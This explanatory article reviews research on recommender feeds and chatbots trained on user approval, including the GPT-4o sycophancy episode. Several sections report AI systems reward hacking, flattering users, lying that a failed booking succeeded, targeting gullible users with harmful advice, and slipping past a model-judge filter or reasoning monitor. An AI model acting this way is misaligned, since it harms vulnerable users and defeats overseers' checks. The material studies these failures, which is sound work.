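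Studies of real people can easily credit a recommender with things those people would have done anyway. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat, but who might otherwise have searched for a hat and reached the same page. Earlier studies that only counted clicks credited recommenders with roughly 10–30% of website activity and revenue, which is probably too high.

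One solution is to use bots instead of people. For *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), researchers created more than 150 Google accounts and had bots watch videos from real people's viewing histories, each for half as long as the person had. YouTube then treated the bots much like those people. Since bots have no tastes, the researchers could choose what they watched next and see how the recommendations changed. When bots with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, YouTube's recommendations quickly stopped reflecting that history, according to a summary in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). This suggests that the recommender doesn't keep pushing extremist videos on people who want to stop watching them. But because bots have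 no opinions, the experiment can't show whether watching such videos makes people want to keep watching them.

Liu and colleagues recruited 8,883 people for four experiments on a site they built to resemble YouTube, stocked with real videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, participants started with one video and then chose up to four more. After each video, some saw three recommendations from the same side as that video and one from the other side. The rest saw two from each side. A session took 15 to 30 minutes.

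Participants chose their own videos, so those who watched a lot of partisan videos may already have been more partisan. Comparing them with people who watched fewer would mix up the effect of the videos with the reasons for choosing them. The researchers instead compared everyone randomly assigned to slanted recommendations with everyone assigned to balanced ones. The two groups should have had similar views at the start, so a later difference would come from the recommendations and the choices they led to.

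The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. The fourth experiment assigned people to sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, and also found little change. The first video did affect the attitudes of political moderates, which suggests that the surveys could detect a change.

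Liu and colleagues conclude that their results don't support the popular claim that YouTube radicalises its users en masse. They don't rule out effects of long exposure, effects on a small group of vulnerable people, or effects of the recommender before YouTube changed it in 2019. They also mention an experiment by Haroon and colleagues with over 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges made people's news viewing more balanced but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

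### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The clearest evidence that a real feed can change opinions comes from an experiment on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, chosen at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 who finished, 3,759 had previously used the ranked feed and 1,206 the chronological one, so the experiment could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

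| Change in standard deviations | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Users who switched on the algorithmic feed were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively than those who stayed on the chronological feed, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Republicans and independents seem to account for these shifts, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

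Switching the algorithm on and switching it off probably have different effects because people follow accounts they find in the ranked feed. Those who switched it on were more likely to start following conservative activists. Their chronological feeds would then have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left the chronological setting. People who later switch the algorithm off still follow those accounts, so they keep seeing much of what it led them to.

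During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed and found no detectable effect on their political attitudes. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* cites another null result, in which users who saw less from like-minded sources didn't measurably change their attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues also got a null result when they switched the algorithm off, so such findings can't rule out that the algorithm had already changed users' attitudes.

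This explanation is uncertain. People on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, and they may react differently to a ranked feed for reasons the survey didn't capture, though adjusting for age, education and other recorded differences left the results much the same. It is also unclear whether X gained anything from the changed opinions. Engagement rose, but that may be because people enjoyed the ranked feed more. The experiment shows that a recommender influenced its users and that the influence stayed in the lists of accounts they follow. A system would learn to make users more conservative only if conservative users were more profitable, which the experiment doesn't show.

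Another experiment on X did change how people felt about the other party. Researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in the ranked feed. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) notes that the effects on these feelings were stronger than in the Meta studies. The intervention targeted the hostile posts directly, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once.

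### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

A chatbot can argue with each user individually, so it might be better than a feed at changing minds. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that resembled the popular services and got 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. Participants knew only that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. Other participants used the same chatbot without the instruction, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

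Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In votes on a hypothetical payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point shift could be due to chance, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, which includes zero.

This is partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants in the covert group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. When it did mention basic income, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings to raise the subject got more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, and were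 no more persuaded.

The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately after it ended. In a side experiment, participants discussed social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Their views moved by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. Even if the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would still be several times as large as the covert campaign's.

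The chatbot followed fixed instructions and did not learn from its results, so the experiment tested influence, not a feedback loop. Still, the results from Velez and colleagues give some idea of what a loop would reward. Participants in the covert group found the chatbot more biased and were less willing to keep using it, by a little over a tenth of a standard deviation each, although they sent about as many messages as the others. A reward model that stands in for users' preferences also scored the covert replies well above openly persuasive ones. Training on user approval would therefore probably discourage the kind of argument that changed the most minds, at least when it challenges what people believe. The experiment hardly tested arguments that support people's beliefs, which users might well reward.

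### What short experiments can miss

Suppose a recommender shifts its users' opinions by 0.002 standard deviations a week. After eight weeks the shift would be 0.016, and an experiment as precise as the chatbot one would probably miss it, because it can reliably detect only shifts of about 0.05 or more. If the drift continued at the same rate for five years, it would reach 0.52, which is larger than the effect of the open conversation. The drift might instead stop after a month, because people tire of a subject or hear other views elsewhere. The weekly surveys in the chatbot experiment showed no clear growth, but they were too imprecise to rule out a drift this slow.

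Some attitudes may take longer to change than others. The University of St. Gallen, where one of the researchers who studied X works, suggests this is why the ranked feed changed opinions on current issues but not party loyalty. Short experiments are better at ruling out fast effects than slow ones. If half an hour of slanted videos regularly radicalised people, Liu and colleagues would very probably have seen it.

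When an experiment is run can matter as much as how long it lasts. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) modelled a switch to a chronological feed on X over many months. The switch reduced engagement on average, but increased it in about a third of the months. Results from seven weeks in the summer of 2023 may therefore not be typical of X, which has since rebuilt its ranking around a new model.

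Experiments that change individual users' feeds also leave everyone else's unchanged. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* points out that people moved to a chronological feed still see posts that their friends found through a ranked feed and then shared, so the comparison misses part of the algorithm's effect.

The shared model also makes feedback loops harder to study. A participant's clicks and follows change what that person sees next, so an experiment on X includes a personal loop. But X trains its ranking model on all its users, and a few thousand participants hardly affect it. To measure the whole loop, a company would have to divide its users into separate communities, train a separate model on each community's data, and retrain those models many times.

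## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

People came to like the chatbot that quietly argued against them less, so a company that trains on its users' approval is more likely to end up with a chatbot that agrees too readily. Several companies have trained chatbots on live users' reactions, with side effects ranging from needless goodbyes to the flattery of the GPT-4o update. Experiments with simulated users have produced much worse behaviour, including lies and encouragement to take drugs, but the experimental conditions favoured such behaviour.

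### How reactions become rewards

Engineers turn annotators' choices between pairs of replies, called preference labels, into scores by fitting a reward model in which

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two replies' scores. Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of one point predicts that 73% of people will prefer the higher-scoring reply.

Users usually give a thumbs-up to a single reply, without comparing it to another. Engineers can train a model to predict how likely a reply is to get a thumbs-up, and use that probability as the reward. Retention, the share of users who come back after a given number of days, is harder to use, because a return visit can't be traced to any one reply. Companies therefore look for quicker signals that correlate with retention, and use retention to compare finished models.

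An early published example comes from Chai, an app where people talk to artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) labelled each reply by what the user did next. One scheme counted a reply as good if the user kept talking, and another counted it as good unless the user pressed the button for a different reply. They trained reward models to predict these labels. The chatbot then wrote four replies to every message and sent the one the reward model scored highest. A thirty-day test on new users compared three reward models with the same chatbot without one.

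| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations the most did the least to improve retention. People may keep typing because they enjoy the conversation or because they haven't yet got what they wanted.

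Chai intended the increase in engagement, and the study measured no other effects on users. The study also didn't complete the feedback loop, because the language model itself never changed. Irvine and colleagues planned to complete the loop next by alternately training the language model and the reward model on the latest conversations.

### Hearts on Meta's assistant

Meta has trained the language model itself on users' reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, first looked for a reaction to Meta AI, the company's general assistant, that correlated with user retention. They chose the heart that users can attach to a reply. When the share of hearts on a new user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are only correlations,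 because people who already like the assistant may both give hearts and come back, in which case getting more hearts from them wouldn't make them stay.

Users put a heart on only about one reply in a thousand, so the researchers built a training set of a million replies in which one in ten had a heart. They trained a model on this set to predict which replies would get one. They then trained a large Llama 3 model with three rewards. The rewards for helpfulness and safety came from annotators' judgments and had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The third reward was the predicted chance of a heart, and its weight varied between versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live A/B test.

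| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In the largest gain, hearts rose from about 100 per 100,000 replies to 128. Replies stayed about the same length but became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship.

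The extra goodbyes were a case of reward hacking. People tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. Meta found that people also tend to give its AI characters a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation. With the higher weight on hearts, the assistant sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in that version, but in one of their examples from the version with the lower weight, the assistant answers a greeting by saying that it was nice chatting. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

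Users rarely give hearts to refusals, even justified ones, so the heart model tended to score refusals low. Filtering such examples out of its training data hardly helped, and the researchers relied on the safety reward to compensate. The heart model was also poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, so the assistant's accuracy depended on the other rewards, and the helpfulness score fell as the weight on hearts grew.

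### When training increases agreement

A cheerful tone is harmless in itself. Sycophancy does more damage when the user is wrong and the chatbot agrees. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training by reward makes this more common. They start from the earlier formula for reference models, in which training multiplies a reply's probability by exp(r/λ), with *r* the reward and λ the strength of the penalty. For a user with a false belief, training increases agreement if and only if

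average of exp(r/λ) over agreeing replies > average of exp(r/λ) over correcting replies

where both averages cover the replies that the reference model would write. If the penalty is strong, this amounts to asking whether agreeing replies have the higher average reward. If the penalty is weak, a few replies with very high rewards can decide the outcome.

Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the reference model agrees 20% of the time. Each reply that corrects the user earns a reward of 1. Nine in ten of the agreeing replies earn 0, and the rest are so warm and fluent that they earn 3 each. Agreeing replies therefore earn an average of 0.3, well below the 1 that corrections earn.

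| Penalty strength λ | Agreement after training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 17% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 58% |

The same reward makes the model slightly more truthful under light training and much more sycophantic under heavy training. An engineer who checked only the average rewards, or only a lightly trained model, would expect no trouble. A model that assigns very high probability to the correct answers is at less risk, because training can't reinforce a behaviour that never occurs.

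The rewards come from people's comparisons of replies. If the formula for preference labels fits their choices, the average reward for agreeing replies minus the average for correcting replies equals the average log-odds that people prefer the agreeing reply. This average can be negative even when most people prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose that 55% of people prefer the agreeing reply in nine pairs out of ten, while 95% prefer the correction in the tenth. The average is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 = −0.11, so the reward model gives correcting replies a higher reward on average, because the preference for correction in the tenth pair is much stronger than the preference for agreement in the others.

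Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, because people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. They haven't tested this. A user who gives a thumbs-up is judging a reply to their own prompt, unlike an independent annotator.

The researchers tested how often public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer, and for each one had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, the model became more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less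 so on the others, as the average rewards predicted. Because the reward favoured correction on most questions, training can increase or reduce sycophancy overall.

### Where sycophancy enters training

Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy in today's models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then on preferences. The table gives sycophancy scores just before and after the preference stage.

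| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a right answer when the user objects | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Validates users and avoids challenging them | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was present before that training. In OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, in a later stage that rewards answers a computer can check. Sycophancy can therefore grow even when the reward doesn't come from people's approval.

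Yang and colleagues acknowledge an important gap in this finding. Larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example answers. That training could have given them a tendency to agree with users, which the small models then learned by imitation. The researchers also found that, in all three models' preference data, the chosen replies activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones did. The preference data therefore did push towards sycophancy, even where the scores didn't rise.

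People's preferences also vary with who is judging and what they judge. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large sets of human comparisons. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in a set from crowdworkers, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in a set from annotators in five countries. Much of this difference came from cases where agreeing was right. But when users made invalid claims about morals or other people, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while the annotators from five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable one. This fits the conjecture that users judge replies to themselves more leniently, though the sets also differ in their questions and instructions.

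These results don't conflict with Shapira and colleagues' condition, which gives the direction of the change but not its size. But they make it harder to attribute any one model's sycophancy to preference data. None of the results covers repeated retraining on feedback from a chatbot's own users, where a small advantage for flattery can compound.

### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how far such a loop can go using simulated users, since no company would let researchers test this on real people. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model held thousands of conversations with a second language model, which played the user and rated them. The researchers gave the best-rated sixteenth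 a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down. They then updated the model with KTO, a method that learns from single good and bad examples without needing pairs, and started the next round with the updated model.

They set up four situations in which they expected trouble:

- In therapy-talk, a user describes a problem, such as a temptation to use drugs, and wants encouragement.
- In booking-assistance, the chatbot tries to book a flight or another ticket with a tool that always fails. The user can't see the failure.
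- In action-advice, the user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and later rates the conversation in the light of what happened.
- In political-questions, the user's wording reveals a political opinion.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in every situation and grew more extreme. The therapy chatbot came to encourage drug use, violence and theft. The political chatbot, already sycophantic, learned to endorse even extreme views. The action-advice chatbot left out the drawbacks of the harmful choice, and more of the simulated users then made that choice.

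Admitting an error had tended to earn the booking chatbot bad ratings, so it learned three ways to avoid doing so. It told users the booking had succeeded, kept asking for details as though nothing had gone wrong, or cast doubt on the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The same training also increased harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

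In these runs every user rewarded the harmful behaviour, which is least believable in therapy-talk, since many people would think better of a therapist who told them a hard truth. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and others, who did not. The descriptions of gameable users also made them seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from the text and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sound advice. The targeting also appeared in a separate check in which no user was described as gullible.

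This hypothetical example shows why a small group of gameable users is enough to reinforce harmful replies. Suppose these users approve of 90% of harmful replies and 40% of good ones, while other users approve of 10% of harmful replies and 70% of good ones.

| Policy | Approval when 2% of users are gameable |
|---|---|
| Good replies to everyone | 69.4% |
| Harmful replies to everyone | 11.6% |
| Harmful replies to gameable users only | 70.4% |

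Giving harmful replies to every user would sharply lower the score, but giving them only to the 2% who are gameable raises it by a percentage point, which would count as an improvement in an A/B test. Someone who read a hundred random conversations would expect to find two harmful ones. If the gameable group were smaller, the overall score would rise by less, but a harmful reply would have the same advantage with any user the model had identified as gameable.

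Standard tests missed most of this. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the differences disappeared when 2% of users were gameable. Those tests contain few of the cues that trigger the behaviour.

Williams and colleagues also asked one of the therapy models to write its reasoning before answering. The model almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user, and only rarely wrote about exploiting anyone. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so we can't tell from this whether the model was planning anything. But a monitor looking for stated bad intentions would have missed most of these cases.

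### Safety data and model judges

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour from two public datasets into every round of training. This had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. In therapy-talk it backfired, because the model kept encouraging harmful behaviour but scored better on the public tests. A company that relied on those tests would have thought the model had become safer.

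The other remedy was to have a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a longer list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried keeping the rejected conversations as negative examples, much as Cursor did with its coding agent's broken tool calls. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently the best, and the benefits of the promising ones didn't reliably add up when they were combined.

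Filtering failed in two ways. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge recognised the harmful conversations and removed them. The model still became harmful because, among the borderline conversations that remained, the slightly more indulgent ones had better ratings. Training strengthened this indulgence until the model produced replies the judge would have rejected. A judge that checks replies before users see them could still catch many of these.

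In booking-assistance, the filter changed which unwanted behaviour the model learned. The judge spotted false claims of success, so the model stopped making them and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the judge often missed. Users may never suspect this either, whereas they would eventually discover that a ticket they were told about didn't exist.

### How realistic the simulated users are

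The simulation made harmful behaviour easy to learn. The researchers chose situations where they expected problems and wrote the instructions that determined how users rated replies. In action-advice, users who made the harmful choice then had a good experience, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. Users' ratings were also the only reward. At Meta, rewards for helpfulness and safety counterbalanced the hearts, and the side effects were a bubbly tone and too many goodbyes.

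Their defence is that the users who reward harmful replies need not be typical. If a chatbot can learn to target 2% of users, a few such people are enough, and they can have ordinary reasons for their ratings. People like to hear that they are right, and they rate a reply before its consequences arrive. They can't see when a booking has failed, so an honest and careful user could reward the lie that it succeeded as readily as a gullible one. Some may also give misleading ratings on purpose.

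Real services have vulnerable users. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The finding doesn't show that those people give high ratings to replies that harm them. To learn to target them, a model would also need enough ratings from them and a way to recognise them from what they type.

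Evidence from real people is limited to milder cases. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding answers. Paid evaluators are harder to mislead than users, since a model usually has no information about the particular person who will judge it. The simulation is therefore good evidence that ordinary training can find and exploit this kind of weakness if the ratings contain it, but it provides little evidence of how often they do.

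### The GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a company training a chatbot on users' approval and regretting it. The updated chatbot flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT's models on many reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. Engineers usually test several small changes separately, then combine the successful ones in a single update.

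This update combined several changes, including changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each change, including the added reward for thumbs-up ratings, had looked beneficial by itself, and the finished model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The company gave these results and the favourable A/B tests more weight than the doubts of its expert testers, some of whom were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy as such.

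The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which was the fastest way to reduce the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account that followed, OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, can now block a release even if the A/B tests look good and the only evidence is testers' judgment. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch. These changes mainly affect how the company decides what to release,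 so they would catch a sycophantic model but not remove the reason training produced it.

The OpenAI case doesn't prove that thumbs-up data caused the sycophancy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward signal puts flattery at a disadvantage of 0.30, and that three changes, one of them the thumbs-up signal, each favour it by 0.12. With one change flattery is at −0.18, and with two it is at −0.06, so every test of a single change looks safe. All three together bring it to +0.06, and training starts to reinforce it. Removing the thumbs-up signal would then have prevented the failure, but so would removing either of the other changes. To measure the signal's effect, OpenAI would have to train the same update with and without it, and the company's account reports no such comparison.

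Other evidence suggests that user feedback was a cause, but does not isolate the effect of the new signal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams, investigating after the release, concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. That is more definite than the company's public account. However, Altman described the March version as already too sycophantic, and that version predated the signal added in the April update. User feedback may still have contributed, because OpenAI describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models, and earlier versions had probably learned from them too.

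Users in the A/B trial preferred the new version, but within days many others were complaining about it in public. Those who complained may have been atypical, or the trial may have been too short for its users to tire of the flattery. Either way, the trial users' approval helped get a sycophantic update released.

### Retention and the decisions that followed

User preferences appear to have shaped GPT-4o well before April, according to *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues (reposted by Low, 2025). Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users a pair of replies and asked which they preferred. OpenAI trained on the results, a method that staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions of the model that relied heavily on LUPO scored hardly any better on internal tests of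 science and reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, and the number of people using ChatGPT each day rose sharply.

According to people who worked on the model, some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make it unsafe. Engineers kept using them because they worked so well with users. Most of the sources are anonymous, and the rise in daily users could partly reflect other improvements to the product. But the report describes the same combination as the April update, in which approval and use were strong and the doubts were harder to measure.

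Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average in a study OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study included a month-long trial with 981 people and a survey of thousands more. Lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often, so heavy use may not have caused their problems. In either case, their frequent use doesn't show that the product was good for them, which weakens OpenAI's defence of its attention to retention on the ground that people come back to a product because it is useful.

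GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less agreeable, and outside experts judged it safer for people in distress. Many users found it cold and asked for the old model back, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by year's end. In December, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and said that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings such as LM Arena, according to the Journal report in Low.

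By then, OpenAI had adjusted its training so that user feedback couldn't have too much influence. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company balances this feedback against expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT can be warm without being overly agreeable. That is plausible, since giving user feedback a low weight led to a much better trade-off in Meta's experiment than giving it a high one. But OpenAI still had a commercial reason to raise the weight again, and outsiders couldn't see how high the weight was.

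OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite protests from some of the 0.1% of users who, by the company's count, still chose it every day, Fortune (2026) reported. In June, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records that included its work on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Eight states have since sued the company over ChatGPT's risks to vulnerable people, Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports. Internal records could show details missing from the public accounts, such as how much weight user feedback had in each version of GPT-4o and whether anyone trained a version without it.

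## Selection by tuning, A/B tests and markets

A behaviour can spread because people keep the versions of a system that have it, whatever each version was trained to do. A favourable A/B test helped the sycophantic GPT-4o in this way. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, made the same general argument about firms, that markets select them by the profit they actually make, whatever their owners intended. He objected to economists' usual assumption that firms maximise profit, because nobody can follow this rule when the future is uncertain and each decision has a range of possible results. He argued instead that firms that lose money disappear and firms that make some profit survive, so a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals.

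Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon everyone still driving is on that road, and an observer might credit them with foresight. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic moves too, although no driver has changed route. Someone who knows where the petrol is can predict the traffic without asking the drivers. In the same way, someone who knows which metric a company uses to choose between models can predict some traits of the surviving models, even if neither the designers nor the models were aiming for those traits.

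Alchian also stressed luck. In an example he took from the mathematician Émile Borel, a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Companies that run many A/B tests also get some winners by luck. If a company tests 200 changes that do nothing, and adopts any that wins by a margin that chance produces one time in forty, it will adopt about five. Larger trials don't reduce that number if the company keeps the same standard, but they make a behaviour that raises the metric more likely to win.

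### A game against one's past self

Selection can also bring out a behaviour even when engineers chose the training method to avoid it. Krueger and colleagues showed this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous choice.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

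Defecting earns the learner 0.5 more in the current round, whatever it did in the previous one, but cooperating adds 1 to its reward in the next round. The learner therefore earns 0 a round if it always cooperates and −0.5 if it always defects.

The researchers trained the learner only on its current reward, so it should defect. Despite the names, defecting is the behaviour they wanted. Cooperating stands for steering, because the learner gives up some reward now to improve the situation it will face next. A recommender does the same if it provokes its users today to get more clicks tomorrow. Training only on current reward is meant to prevent this.

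The learners almost always defected under ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which tunes many learners at once. It regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth of the learners with copies of the best-scoring fifth, then randomly varies settings such as how fast each one learns. In large populations, the learners often began to cooperate, although each still trained only on its current reward.

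The payoffs explain why. If a learner cooperates with a fixed probability *p*, its average reward is

p − 0.5p − 0.5

The first term is the benefit of having cooperated last time, and the second is the cost of cooperating now. Training responds only to the cost, so it lowers *p*. The tuning step compares learners by their rewards, which also include the benefit, so it favours a higher *p*. Tuning had more influence when it ran more often or had more learners to choose from.

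Cooperation appeared even when the tuning step ran after every round, too soon for an investment to pay off before the next comparison. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it receives the benefit of that earlier cooperation when the comparison takes place.

The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. The researchers also tried a short-sighted form of Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the user-tampering simulation. Because this learner usually repeats its last choice, it mostly compares cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, with defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5. It ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. The researchers had to arrange the starting conditions to get this result; otherwise, it always learned to defect.

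### Selecting recommenders for accuracy

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A recommender predicts which article each user will click on and puts one at the top. Seeing an article increases that type of user's interest in the topic, and users visit more often if they like the top article. The researchers trained 20 recommenders, each with its own copy of the site, and compared runs without population-based training to runs with it, which selected for accuracy every ten steps.

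Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster, and interests changed more overall. More accurate recommenders might cause more change as a side effect, so the researchers tested whether selection favoured steering by comparing recommenders with the same accuracy. Recommenders under selection caused less change than the others when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. This suggests that only fairly accurate recommenders could benefit from changing their users.

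The simulation was built so that users would change, and the result held only if the user types started about equally common and the mix of users shifted faster than their interests. The result is evidence that selection can speed up a drift that is already possible.

The researchers also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. In the game, a learner that cooperates loses 0.5, while the learner that takes its place gains 1. Cooperating therefore helps a rival, so selection no longer favours cooperation. Cooperation fell almost to the level seen without selection, although it still reached 20% in some runs with ten learners and a tuning step after every round.

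On the news site, context swapping had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed under selection. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this case because the copies of the site diverge and the best recommendations for one group of users may be wrong for the next. Without selection, context swapping mainly made the recommenders learn less well.

### What repeated A/B tests could select for

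A company that runs one A/B test after another has an outer loop similar to the one Krueger and colleagues studied, because the winner of each test becomes the starting point for the next variants. Their study did not cover A/B tests.

Suppose people use version A of an app for 30 minutes a day. Version B is a little annoying at first but forms a habit, so its users spend 28 minutes on the first day and one minute more each day, reaching 34 on the seventh. A one-day test would favour A, as would training on immediate responses. A seven-day test would favour B, which averages 31 minutes a day to A's 30. By the end of the week, the company is measuring B on users B has already changed. That change could be harmless, since people may need a few days to find their way around a better product, but the average doesn't show whether they have done that or formed a habit they would rather not have.

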